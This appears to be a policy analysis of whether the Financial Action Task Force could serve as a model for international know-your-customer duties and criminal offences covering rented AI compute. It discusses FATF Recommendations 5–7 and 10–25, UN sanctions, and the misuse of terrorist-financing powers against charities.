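# The Financial Action Task Force as a model for worldwide know-your-customer duties on AI computing power

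## The FATF and the idea of customer checks for computing power

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets the international standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing. Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds as lawful income, and proliferation financing means providing money or financial services for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. The standards consist of 40 Recommendations, which states implement through their own laws. States also review one another's compliance, and the FATF publishes the names of jurisdictions that fall well short. When a bank asks a new customer for a passport, or asks a company who owns it, the bank is usually following a law based on one of these Recommendations.

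Some writers on AI policy want a similar check on customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed one for the United States. They took the idea from banking and thought it would need consistent rules abroad to stay effective in the long run. The FATF is a natural precedent for spreading such rules, since it has brought customer checks into most of the world's banking law without a treaty of its own. How well the precedent fits depends on how the FATF works and how computing power differs from banking.

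### From temporary task force to permanent body

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, created the FATF at its Paris summit in July 1989. Member governments still traced the body to that summit in the declaration that opens the FATF's *Ministers renew the mandate of the Financial Action Task Force until 2020*. The FATF started with 16 members and the narrow job of studying how criminals laundered money, especially drug money, and proposing countermeasures. It issued its first 40 Recommendations in 1990. The original plan was for the work to end that year, but the members repeatedly extended the mandate.

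The FATF's remit also grew. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the members added terrorist financing, with eight special recommendations and later a ninth. According to the FATF's anniversary history, *20 years*, they also made a political commitment to act quickly and called on all other countries to do the same; further pressure came mainly from peer review. In February 2012 the FATF merged the special recommendations with its money-laundering recommendations to form the present 40 Recommendations, and added proliferation financing. In the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), ministers dropped the end date from the FATF's mandate.

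The FATF now has 40 members, of which 38 are jurisdictions and two are organisations (the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council). The jurisdictions include the United States, China, India, Japan, Brazil and most of the larger European economies. Russia is also one of the 38, but the FATF has suspended its membership.

Nine regional bodies, including ones for the Caribbean, West Africa and the Asia-Pacific, extend the standards to nearly all other countries. Each must endorse the Recommendations, evaluate its members by the agreed method and publish the results. The FATF decides which bodies qualify. According to *Global Network*, a page by the Caribbean body (CFATF), the FATF and these nine bodies together include more than 200 jurisdictions. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also assess countries by the same method.

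That figure counts governments that have signed up, and it is a poor guide to results. At a press conference on 30 October 2026, FATF President Giles Thomson said that evaluators had rated effectiveness as low for 84 per cent of the outcomes they assessed in the world's least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

The FATF makes decisions in its plenary, a meeting of all members held at least three times a year, normally in February, June and October. The plenary adopts standards and reports, admits members, sets the budget and appoints the president, who serves for two years. It decides by consensus, so a determined member can hold up a new standard. A small secretariat supports the work from the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies. Members pay for the work through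 a flat fee plus a share that varies by country.

States that belong only to a regional body can send delegates through it and join the working groups, but they have no seat of their own in the plenary. The FATF has been trying to give these states a larger role. Its account of the June 2026 plenary reports a new consultative group for the chairs of the regional bodies, and Jamaica and Nigeria took part as guests in their own right (FATF, 2026). Still, about 40 members write the rules that some 200 jurisdictions then apply.

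### Commitments without a treaty

None of this rests on a treaty, and the FATF's mandate states that it is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015), a commentary from Oxford University Press, classes the earlier mandate as soft law, meaning norms that states agree to follow without binding themselves legally. The Council of the European Union's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2026) records that, before the FATF's ministerial meeting of April 2026, EU governments authorised the European Commission to sign the ministers' declaration as a "non-binding instrument".

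FATF members make a political commitment to implement the Recommendations in full, let experts from other states examine their compliance, and accept publication of the findings. A government that neglects a Recommendation breaks no treaty with the FATF, but it must answer to its peers for a critical public report. If the failings are serious enough, the FATF may also put the country on a list that banks in other countries consult. Some Recommendations overlap with duties that are binding for other reasons, notably the UN Security Council's financial sanctions. The FATF helps states apply these sanctions and then assesses how well they have done so.

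FATF standards legally bind private firms only where national law imposes them. According to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), US banks use FATF listings in their risk assessments, but their obligations come from US statutes, regulations and sanctions.

This informality is useful because the plenary can change a standard at an ordinary meeting once members agree, without ratification. In October 2018 it extended Recommendation 15 to virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies, and in June 2026 it added a humanitarian exemption to Recommendation 6, on sanctions against terrorists. National parliaments and regulators still have to implement such changes, which can take years.

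The Recommendations also give states some freedom in how they comply. On its page for the standards, the FATF (2012) explains that countries have different legal and financial systems and so cannot all take identical measures. This freedom comes mainly from the risk-based approach, in which governments and firms first work out where the risk of abuse lies and then fit their controls to it. In the *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026), ministers called this approach the cornerstone of the standards. For example, a bank may do little more than confirm the identity of a teacher who opens an account for her salary, but it should ask much more of a newly formed company that has owners in three countries and expects large transfers from a fourth.

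Firms that fear punishment tend to apply know-your-customer rules too strictly and turn away harmless customers. This is one reason the FATF amended Recommendation 1 in February 2025. States must now allow and encourage simplified measures where the risk is lower. By the same logic, a bank need not treat every customer with a link to a grey-listed country as suspect.

### Compute and the firms that supply it

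Compute is the processing power of specialised chips used to train and run AI models. These chips perform many simple calculations in parallel, and developers use thousands of them wired together in data centres. Most developers rent compute from a provider, usually a cloud company, rather than owning the chips or the buildings. They send their work to the provider over the internet, so a customer can be on another continent.

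The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have fractional parts. Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, again and again as it processes text. A common rule of thumb for the total is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one:

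training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would thus need about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. At that rate, one chip would need almost 2,400 years to train the model, and ten thousand chips would need about 87 days.

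US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which describes a chip's speed regardless of how long it runs. TPP is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operations, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. If the chip in the example reaches its peak with 16-bit numbers, its TPP is 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, and 10,000 such chips have a combined TPP of 160 million. An official can calculate TPP from a specification sheet before a sale or rental, but the FLOP total of a training run depends on what the customer does later.

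Providers are nevertheless in a good position to estimate it. They bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim point out that a provider can convert chip-hours into total operations without looking at the customer's data or code. In the example, the customer would be billed for some 21 million chip-hours. At peak speed, the chips would perform 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, which is the most 16-bit work the customer could have done but two and a half times the true figure.

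Suppliers are a possible point of control because these runs are so large. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that the compute used in training grew by a factor of 55 million between 2010 and the early 2020s. Because few organisations can build facilities for work of this size, many ambitious developers must use a provider, much as someone moving a large sum abroad must normally use a bank. This makes the provider a gatekeeper. A rented chip is also easier to control than an exported one. An exporting state cannot recall a chip that has left the country or decide what its owner does with it, but a provider can see how much each customer uses and cut off access at any moment.

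In banking, the gatekeeper's duty is called customer due diligence, or know-your-customer (KYC). A bank must identify the customer and its owners, learn the purpose of the business and monitor it over time. Egan and Heim's version would apply only above a threshold of total operations, so it would not affect a student who rents a few chips. Above that threshold, providers would keep records, report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government, and refuse those whom the government has barred. When Egan and Heim wrote, US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting advanced chips. On 19 November 2026, the US government published an interim final rule on remote access to such chips.

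The scheme has gaps, several of which Egan and Heim acknowledge. A technology company that trains models in its own data centres has no outside supplier to check it, and they suggest only tentatively that such firms might keep equivalent records. A customer could split a large job among several providers, each of which would see only a modest order. Better training methods lower the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold would miss more and more of what it was meant to catch, and the government would have to keep revising it. The proposal also covers only the development of models, leaving the large-scale use of trained models to be addressed separately.

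In 2023 most large cloud companies were American, so a US rule could reach far without an international body. But customers who dislike the check can look for a provider elsewhere. Egan and Heim worried that under a blanket US ban on Chinese cloud customers, American firms would lose business and China would be pushed to build its own capacity or find access in other countries. An international standard matters more as the amount of compute outside the reach of US law grows.

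### Two questions about the FATF model

The first question is whether a body similar to the FATF could make states adopt compute-supply offences, which are crimes of knowingly supplying chips or compute to a prohibited user or for a prohibited use. Such an offence concerns a few deliberate wrongdoers. Police and prosecutors enforce it, normally after the event, and must prove what the supplier knew.

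A separate question is whether such a body could make states require compute suppliers to check their customers. This duty would apply to every supplier above some size, including those whose customers are all honest. A supervisor would enforce it by inspecting suppliers' procedures, and a supplier could break the rule without serving any prohibited user.

A state could adopt either measure without the other. The FATF requires both in finance, and they support each other, because a supplier that has had to identify its customer will struggle to plead ignorance in court. For compute, however, governments might agree on identifying large customers even if they disagreed about whom to refuse, but they would have to agree on which users and uses to prohibit before they could write a common offence.

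In both cases "make" has to mean political pressure, since the FATF has no other way to force compliance. The task would also probably require a new body or a much wider remit for the FATF. The FATF's members can agree on new tasks only within its mandate, whose stated objective is to protect financial systems and the broader economy from illicit finance.

In finance, the FATF plenary adopts a standard, each state writes it into national law, and firms apply that law to their customers. In the United States, for example, a bank must have internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training, independent testing and continuing checks on customers in proportion to risk. Experts from other states and international bodies review every member's law and its results; the October 2026 plenary adopted the reports on Mexico and the United States. If a country is then listed, foreign banks take the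 listing into account when they judge the risk of doing business with it, which gives its government a reason to repair its laws. A compute standard would need some counterpart to those foreign banks, meaning companies or governments abroad with a reason to be more cautious in dealing with a listed state.

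## Criminal offences and asset freezes that states must adopt

The FATF rules most similar to a compute-supply offence are Recommendations 5, 6 and 7. Recommendation 5 requires states to make terrorist financing a crime. Recommendations 6 and 7 require targeted financial sanctions, under which a state freezes the assets of named persons and forbids anyone to make funds available to them.

A state can satisfy Recommendation 7 with asset freezes alone, without criminalising proliferation financing. The duty to prohibit proliferation financing comes from a UN Security Council resolution, not from these three Recommendations.

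### The terrorist-financing offence

The offence in Recommendation 5 goes back to the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999). Under Article 2, a person commits an offence by unlawfully and wilfully providing or collecting funds, intending or knowing that someone will use them for a terrorist act. The convention covers two kinds of terrorist act. The first is any act that is an offence under the older treaties listed in its annex, which deal with subjects such as hijacking, hostage-taking and bombing. The second is any other act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government.

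After the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council required all UN members, in Resolution 1373, to create a similar offence, whether or not they had joined the convention. Under Recommendation 5, states should base their offence on the convention. The recommendation's interpretive note, which is part of the standard, adds requirements that the convention does not contain.

The prohibited act is providing or collecting funds "by any means, directly or indirectly", so a fundraiser can commit the offence before handing over any money. The offence applies whether the money came from crime or from a legal source such as a salary. In October 2015 the FATF added the financing of travel by people who go abroad to commit terrorist acts or to give or receive terrorist training.

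The meaning of "funds" has been harder to settle. In a case that Ukraine brought against Russia over support for armed groups in eastern Ukraine, the International Court of Justice (2024) held that the word covers resources provided or collected for their monetary value and excludes the means of committing terrorism, such as weapons and training camps. The Court reached this view even though the convention's definition begins with "assets of every kind". According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal blog, the Court's reading of "funds" was one of two interpretive findings that severely undermined Ukraine's case. One of the judges disagreed in *Separate opinion of Judge Bhandari*, writing that the definition does include weapons.

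In October 2016 the FATF replaced "funds" with "funds or other assets" throughout the note to Recommendation 5, and extended the definition to include oil, other natural resources and other assets that someone might use to obtain funds. A state that wrote the Court's narrow reading into its criminal code might therefore fall short of Recommendation 5.

The mental element is intention or knowledge, so carelessness is not enough, but the interpretive note requires states to let courts infer what a person knew or intended from objective circumstances. Prosecutors can still find this hard. *Separate opinion, partly concurring and partly dissenting of Judge ad hoc Tuzmukhamedov* points out that Ukraine had to prove both a special intent to terrorise civilians and the financier's intention or knowledge that the money would serve that purpose. Many of the attacks had struck real or perceived military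 targets. Russia had appointed Tuzmukhamedov as a judge for this case, but both requirements follow from the convention's wording.

Under the convention, financing terrorism can be an offence even if nobody used the funds to commit one. Recommendation 5 goes further and requires states to criminalise financing a terrorist organisation or an individual terrorist even without a link to a specific act, so paying the rent on a group's office can be an offence. This requirement is the FATF's largest addition to the treaty, and it makes liability depend less on what the money is for and more on who receives it.

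States must also make companies liable. Article 5 of the United Nations convention requires this when someone responsible for a company's management or control commits the offence in that role, and it allows the liability to be criminal, civil or administrative. The FATF's note calls for criminal liability and allows civil or administrative liability only where fundamental principles of domestic law rule out criminal liability. Penalties for both people and companies must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Neither document sets a minimum sentence or fine.

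The convention also requires a state either to extradite a suspect found on its territory to a state with jurisdiction or to submit the case to its own prosecutors. It may not refuse legal help because of bank secrecy, or merely because it considers the offence political. Under the interpretive note, the offence must apply even if the terrorists are in a different country from the person who pays them.

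States must also treat terrorist financing as a predicate offence for money laundering, meaning a crime whose proceeds it is illegal to launder. The ordinary controls on banks then apply to payments that finance terrorism.

A weakness in a country's terrorist financing offence can have consequences for the whole country. When the FATF put Iraq on its grey list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring in June 2026, it wanted Iraq to investigate and prosecute terrorist financing better and to fix the legal definition of the offence, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Terrorist Financing Developments You Shouldn't Miss from FATF*.

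### Freezing the assets of listed people

Convicting someone takes time, and the state must be able to reach the defendant. Recommendation 6 requires states to freeze the funds or other assets of people and groups on terrorism lists without waiting for a conviction. A person or group can be listed in two ways.

Resolution 1267 (1999) required states to freeze the Taliban's assets, and later resolutions extended the freeze to al-Qaida and Islamic State. A Security Council committee decides by consensus whom to list, and every state must then freeze their assets. Under Resolution 1373, each state decides for itself whom to list and considers requests from other states to freeze the assets of people they have identified. The interpretive note requires a state to have reasonable grounds, or a reasonable basis, to suspect or believe that the target meets the criteria, but the state does not have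 to bring criminal proceedings.

States must freeze assets "without delay", which the FATF defines as ideally within hours of a UN listing, or as soon as the authorities have reasonable grounds for a national one. The authorities don't warn the target in advance, because it could then move the money. The ban on making assets available to the target binds everyone in the country, including landlords and cloud companies as well as banks.

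A freeze can come before any hearing, so the procedure for getting off the list matters. In 2008 the European Union's Court of Justice annulled the EU measure that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN list, because he had not had a proper chance to contest the evidence. In 2009 the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson to examine removal requests from people on the al-Qaida list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all members of the Council's sanctions committee agree to keep the name or a member refers the case to the Council.

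People on other UN lists apply for removal through a focal point in the UN secretariat. For national lists, the FATF requires states to let a court or another independent authority review a listing. States must also release assets that were frozen because a bank confused their owner with a listed person of the same name, and let listed people use frozen money for basic living expenses.

### Freezes and prohibitions against weapons proliferation

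Recommendation 7 applies the same freeze to weapons programmes, but only to people and entities that the Security Council or its committees have listed. It has no equivalent of the national lists under Resolution 1373. In practice it covers the sanctions on North Korea and Iran.

The wider prohibition comes from the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004). Every state must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also prohibit attempting, assisting or financing these activities. The resolution is binding because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Chatham House explains that Chapter VII let the Council set rules for all states after finding a threat to international peace.

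FATF evaluators do not consider this prohibition when they assess Recommendation 7. A state could freeze every asset that the UN lists require and be rated well on the Recommendation, yet still breach Resolution 1540 because nothing in its law forbids financing an unlisted group's weapons work. In October 2020, the FATF amended Recommendation 1 to require states and firms to assess the risk of proliferation financing. But it defined that risk as a breach, evasion or failure to carry out the freezes in Recommendation 7, so the amendment created no new offence.

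The return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 showed how closely Recommendation 7 follows the Security Council. The Council had lifted earlier sanctions in stages after the 2015 nuclear agreement. HFW's *Re-imposition of UN sanctions on Iran* explains that any participant in the agreement could report significant non-performance by Iran, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. A permanent member therefore could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process in late August, and Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2025) records that Iran and its partners opposed it.

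Six UN Security Council resolutions on Iran came back into force on the evening of 27 September 2025, New York time. According to the FATF's *Update Re application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran*, they fall under Recommendation 7 because it applies to all current Security Council resolutions that impose targeted financial sanctions to prevent the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. The FATF therefore needed to make only minor changes to the references in its documents. Its evaluators check whether states carry out the freezes. Iran is on the FATF's black list for separate reasons.

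Because the FATF standards depend on UN sanctions, they are affected both when those sanctions end and when they return. In October 2023, when some of the UN restrictions reached their end date, Iran argued that the basis for its treatment under the standards had gone and asked to be removed from them (*Iran Daily*, "Iran calls for its removal from FATF recommendations"). After the snapback of UN sanctions, Russia and China sided with Iran in denying that the old resolutions had validly returned. A government that acts on this view now risks a lower rating from FATF evaluators.

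States can take longer than a few hours to carry out even a clear UN decision. The United Kingdom put 121 UN designations back on its sanctions list on 1 October 2025, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. It had already listed 78 of them. A British firm that checked only the national list would not have seen the other 43 until about three days after the UN measures returned.

The duties described so far differ in who decides whom or what they cover:

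| Duty | FATF standard | Legal basis | Who decides the coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminalise terrorist financing | Recommendation 5 | 1999 convention and Resolution 1373 | The convention and its annexed treaties, then national legislatures |
| Freeze assets of UN-listed terrorists | Recommendation 6 | Resolution 1267 and its successors | Security Council committees |
| Freeze assets of nationally listed terrorists | Recommendation 6 | Resolution 1373 | Each state |
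| Freeze assets linked to weapons programmes | Recommendation 7 | Resolutions on North Korea and Iran | The Security Council and its committees |
| Prohibit help and finance for non-state weapons programmes | None of the three | Resolution 1540 | The resolution, then national legislatures |

### Charities and political opponents

Resolution 1373 does not define terrorism, and national definitions can be very wide. Critics have long argued that governments use the resulting powers against charities and opponents and then cite the FATF as the reason, and there are documented cases of this.

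In July 2020, Serbia's anti-money-laundering authority asked banks for the transaction records of 37 organisations and 20 individuals, including investigative journalists and human-rights groups. In November, UN human-rights experts warned that Serbia was misusing its terrorist-financing law. In December 2020, a few weeks before a general election, Uganda's financial intelligence authority had banks freeze the accounts of the Uganda National NGO Forum and the Uganda Women's Network on suspicion of terrorist financing. It lifted the freezes only after the vote.

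In the same month, Turkey passed a law whose title referred to the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The law let the interior minister suspend association officials facing terrorism charges, and it increased inspections of associations in general. The government presented it as a response to a critical FATF evaluation.

People disagree about how much blame the FATF deserves. A government that wants to silence its critics can use other laws, and no FATF Recommendation called for Serbia to request journalists' bank records. But the FATF gave governments a respectable reason for such measures, and the risk of a bad evaluation encouraged them to look tough. Recommendation 8, its standard on non-profit organisations, made this worse for years by describing the whole sector as particularly vulnerable to terrorist abuse.

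In June 2016 the FATF narrowed Recommendation 8 to make clear that not all non-profit organisations are high-risk and that supervision should concentrate on those that are. It revised the text again in October 2023 to call for focused, risk-based measures, and rewrote its best-practice paper to help states protect charities without unduly disrupting legitimate work. Charities can cite these changes when they challenge their own governments, and evaluators can criticise excessive measures. However, the changes do not repeal national laws that governments passed under the older wording.

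Sanctions raise a related problem for aid agencies. Where a listed group is in control, an agency may have to pay local taxes to the group or deliver food through its officials. The Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes in Resolution 2664 (2022) and kept the exemption for the al-Qaida and Islamic State sanctions in Resolution 2761 (2024). The FATF wrote the exemption into Recommendation 6 in June 2026. The exemption covers money as well as the goods and services needed for aid.

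New Kerala's *FATF Updates Anti-Terror Sanctions to Protect Humanitarian Aid Flow* (2026) describes the change as part of the FATF's work on the unintended consequences of its rules. Some of the risk remains, because Resolution 2664 covers freezes by the Council and its committees and does not oblige a state to make the same allowance for people on its own list. Banks may also refuse lawful payments out of caution. In *International cooperation*, Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta, advises firms not to cut off whole classes of customers and warns that they must not disrupt legitimate charitable funds.

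### Rewriting Recommendation 5 for compute

The elements of Recommendation 5 carry over into a draft offence quite easily:

> A person commits an offence by wilfully supplying advanced chips or compute, directly or indirectly, while intending or knowing that they will go, wholly or partly, to (a) a prohibited AI activity, (b) a prohibited organisation or (c) a prohibited individual. The offence is complete even if no prohibited activity takes place.

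Suppose a reseller rents 10,000 chips for 87 days to a company formed a month earlier. The company pays through an unrelated firm abroad and asks the reseller to split the order among twelve accounts. The company is secretly renting the chips for an organisation that it is illegal to supply.

The reseller's act is clear enough, since it has given access to compute and "directly or indirectly" covers access given through the buyer. A counterpart to "collecting" might cover someone who gathers chips or cloud accounts for a prohibited user but has not yet handed them over.

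Existing terrorist-financing law would be an uncertain substitute for a new offence. Transferable cloud credits have a monetary value and might count as "funds". Direct access to a cluster for designing a weapon looks more like the training camps that the International Court of Justice excluded from that term. The FATF's wider term might cover such access, especially if the customer used the chips to mine cryptocurrency, but its drafters wrote it for assets, and rented compute is mainly a service. Naming compute expressly would be safer. The US offence of material support for terrorists offers a model because it covers services as well as property.

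The reseller's mental state would be much easier to prove under limbs (b) and (c) than under limb (a). A court could infer from the new company, the foreign payer and the twelve accounts together that the reseller knew who was behind the order, which is what (b) and (c) require. Limb (a) depends on the purpose of the run, and chip-hours show only its size. A large run for a medical model may look the same from outside as a run for a prohibited one. A message explaining the customer's plan would help the prosecutor, but careful customers would avoid sending one.

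A reseller that asked no questions would often escape liability. Legislators could extend the offence to recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, but Recommendation 5 does not require this, and doing so would expose ordinary providers to prosecution for failing to guess what their customers were doing. Customer due diligence is a better way to deal with suppliers who avoid finding out.

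The rule that prosecutors need not prove a link to a specific act would work well for the user limbs. If a reseller knowingly gives a prohibited organisation access, the prosecutor need not show which model the organisation trained, or whether it trained one at all. Under the activity limb, the prosecutor would not have to prove that training took place, but the court must still know which kinds of training are illegal.

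Copying the terrorist-financing rule on company liability would not be enough. Article 5 of the United Nations convention applies when a person who manages or controls the company has committed an offence. That would suit a small reseller whose owner negotiated the deal. At a large cloud company, a customer may open an account online without any manager ever learning of the order. An offence of failing to prevent illegal supply, with a defence for firms that had reasonable procedures, would suit such a company better. The United Kingdom already uses this approach for bribery.

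Penalties would have to reflect the value of the business. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the reseller's order is worth about $42 million, so a maximum fine of $1 million would be a minor cost. States could tie the fine to revenue. They could also make the offence a predicate for money laundering, which would make it easier to confiscate the proceeds and give banks a reason to report suspicious payments for compute under the rules they already follow.

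Jurisdiction is harder to arrange. The reseller, the data centre and the customer may be in three countries, and many states extradite a suspect only if the conduct is also a crime under their own law. If each country defined prohibited users differently, the conduct would often not be a crime in both. The terrorist-financing convention solves this problem by requiring states to recognise the same offence and barring them from refusing help merely because the offence is political. A compute offence aimed at a rival power's companies would give states reason to refuse help on political grounds, and no treaty would stop them.

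### Where the definitions could come from

The draft therefore cannot be applied until someone defines "prohibited". No treaty defines a class of prohibited AI activity for this purpose, and no UN list names anyone specifically as a prohibited user of compute. The European Union's AI Act bans certain practices, including some kinds of social scoring, but it is the law of one bloc and was not written to list illegal training runs. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI leaves each party to assess whether to ban particular uses. National export-control lists name foreign companies, but other states have no general duty to adopt them.

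Existing UN measures may already cover some cases. A provider that knowingly helps a private group develop a biological weapon by renting it compute plausibly violates the prohibition on assistance that Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to adopt. Applying that prohibition doesn't require a definition of dangerous AI, because the harm is the weapon. UN sanctions lists may also bar a provider from supplying a listed North Korean entity, at least where compute counts as an asset under the sanctions. But neither the resolution nor the sanctions lists cover a company that trains a powerful general-purpose model without adequate safeguards, or a customer that one government distrusts and another considers a national champion.

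A standard-setting body might try to supply the missing definition. Although the FATF depends on UN law, it has extended the terrorist-financing offence to cover funding terrorist organisations and individual terrorists even when the funding has no link to an attack, and it has broadened the definition of funds. Its glossary also lists the categories of crime that states must treat as predicate offences for money laundering, and in October 2021 it clarified which offences count as environmental crime. A compute body could similarly define technical terms, for example by specifying what counts as an advanced chip or as indirect supply, or by setting a size above which the offence applies.

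The FATF is a weaker precedent for the prohibitions themselves. It enlarged an offence that a treaty had already defined and the Security Council had made compulsory. It lists categories of predicate crime, but it lets each country define the offences in them and does not name the individuals whose assets states must freeze. A new body that drew up its own list of banned users would be claiming a power that the FATF does not have.

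Members would also have to agree on the list. If the body decided by consensus, as the FATF does, the United States and China could each block a list that included their own companies. Legislatures might also object, since a criminal offence must be defined clearly enough for people to know in advance what is illegal. If only the body's members wrote that definition, other states could reasonably object to imprisoning people under it.

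The history of Resolution 1540 suggests that the Security Council could give such an offence a basis without a new treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* traces the resolution to an American proposal in 2003 to criminalise proliferation by non-state actors. The five permanent members negotiated a draft among themselves for months before opening the discussion to the rest of the Council. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, observed that the resolution does not rely on any definition of "terrorist". The Council did not have to settle on one because it prohibited particular weapons activities by any non-state actor. A compute resolution on the same pattern might win agreement if it covered help for private groups seeking such weapons, but agreement would be much less likely if it covered compute for another permanent member's AI companies.

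A body could instead copy Resolution 1373 and tell each state to create its own list. This would avoid the dispute over names, but providers would face different and possibly conflicting prohibitions in each country. It would also give governments a new power over people they dislike. A state that has frozen the bank accounts of a women's network on suspicion of terrorism could cut off an opposition newspaper's cloud service on suspicion of dangerous AI. Any such standard would need criteria for listing, notice of the reasons and independent review from the start. It would also need a rule that ordinary use of compute by charities and journalists is not in itself grounds for suspicion.

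For now, the most workable offence is probably the narrow one of knowingly supplying compute to help a non-state actor obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States could base it on Resolution 1540, and a standard-setting body could help them agree on the mental element, company liability and penalties. The offence would not cover most of the disputed compute trade.

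## Customer checks by banks and other gatekeepers

A criminal offence that requires knowledge is hard to apply to a supplier that never asks who its customer is. In finance, the FATF's preventive duties require firms to ask. Recommendations 10 to 23 set out these duties for banks and other gatekeepers, 24 and 25 deal with the ownership of companies and trusts, and 26 to 28 and 35 cover supervision and penalties.

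An imaginary customer helps show how the checks fit together. Norvale, a two-month-old company that imports machine parts, applies to a bank for a business account. A holding company owns 40 per cent of Norvale, and ten unrelated investors own 6 per cent each. A woman named Ruiz owns 60 per cent of the holding company, and one other shareholder owns the rest. A hired managing director runs Norvale and signs the application.

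### Finding the person behind the company

Recommendation 10 forbids banks from keeping anonymous accounts. A bank must check a customer when it opens an account, when it handles a one-off transaction above $15,000 or €15,000, when it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, and when it doubts the customer information it has on file. To check Norvale, the bank needs the company's name, legal form, address and senior managers, along with independent proof that the company exists, such as an extract from the company register. The bank must also confirm that the managing director has authority to act for Norvale.

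The bank then looks for the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. The interpretive note to Recommendation 10 sets an order for the search. The bank starts with people who have a controlling ownership interest. If it finds nobody, or doubts that those people are in charge, it looks for people who control the customer by other means. It may record the most senior manager instead only if this search also fails.

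States may define a controlling interest by a percentage, and 25 per cent is the usual choice. To find an indirect stake, the bank multiplies the percentages along the chain:

60% × 40% = 24%

Ruiz falls just short of the ownership threshold. Her fellow shareholder in the holding company has 16 per cent, and each investor has 6 per cent. A bank that applied only the ownership test would therefore record the managing director as the beneficial owner, although he may own no shares.

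Ruiz's 24 per cent share of Norvale's profits understates her power. With 60 per cent of the votes in the holding company, she normally decides how it votes its entire 40 per cent of Norvale. The ten investors could outvote her only if at least seven of them acted together. A control test should therefore identify her. If a single investor owned the other 60 per cent of Norvale, that investor would control the company instead.

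The European Union has written both tests into one law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies from July 2027. Article 52 sets the ownership threshold at 25 per cent or more and requires firms to multiply indirect stakes. Under Article 51, firms must look for control by other means "independently of and in parallel to" ownership, so they must keep looking even after they find a large owner. Article 54 covers cases like Ruiz's, in which someone controls an entity that has a direct ownership interest in the customer. Ruiz controls the holding company, whose 40 per cent stake is above the threshold, so she would count as a beneficial owner even if another investor had the remaining 60 per cent.

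A control test on its own has gaps too. In German practice, according to Deloitte Legal, firms may not multiply stakes across levels and instead ask who has a dominant influence over the parent company. That finds Ruiz, but it can overlook a large minority owner:

| Person's position | Indirect stake | 25% ownership test | Control of the holding company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the customer | 24% | Misses the person | Finds the person |
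| Owns 45% of a holding company that owns 60% of the customer, while someone else owns the other 55% | 27% | Finds the person | Misses the person |

Small changes in the threshold can also change who meets it. KG Legal, a Polish law firm, notes that the earlier EU threshold was more than 25 per cent and that the European Commission may lower the new one to 15 per cent for high-risk sectors. If Ruiz bought 1 per cent of Norvale directly, her total of exactly 25 per cent would meet the new threshold but not the old one. Her current 24 per cent would already meet a 15 per cent threshold.

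An ownership threshold helps little if Ruiz puts her shares in her cousins' names. The bank must take reasonable measures to verify what Norvale tells it, which requires an independent source. Recommendation 24, which the FATF tightened in March 2022, is meant to provide one. The FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023) explains that authorities must have access to adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on companies' true owners. Companies must hold this information, and states must also keep it in a register held by a public body or use an equally efficient alternative. Recommendation 25 applies similar duties to trusts, whose trustees must know who provided the assets and who may benefit from them.

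Governments have moved in different directions since then. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ended general public access to ownership registers because it intruded too far on owners' privacy. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the government, a duty Congress had created four years earlier. In November 2025 the United Kingdom, whose register had for years accepted names without checking them, began requiring new company directors to verify their identity.

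### Purpose and risk

Norvale must also explain what it wants the account for. Suppose its director says the company expects to receive about €200,000 a month from a dozen factories and to pay suppliers in two countries. The bank can then compare later payments with this description of normal business.

The bank also uses these answers to rate the customer's risk, and Norvale's short history and layered ownership are reasons to look more closely. Other Recommendations add specific warning signs. If Ruiz were a minister in a foreign government, Recommendation 12 would require the bank to get a senior manager's approval for the relationship and establish where her wealth came from. If the FATF calls for extra checks on customers from a particular country, Recommendation 19 requires the bank to carry them out.

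If the bank cannot complete the basic checks, it must refuse the account and consider reporting the attempt. Under Recommendation 17, the bank may rely on another regulated firm to identify Norvale, but it remains responsible if that firm does the job badly.

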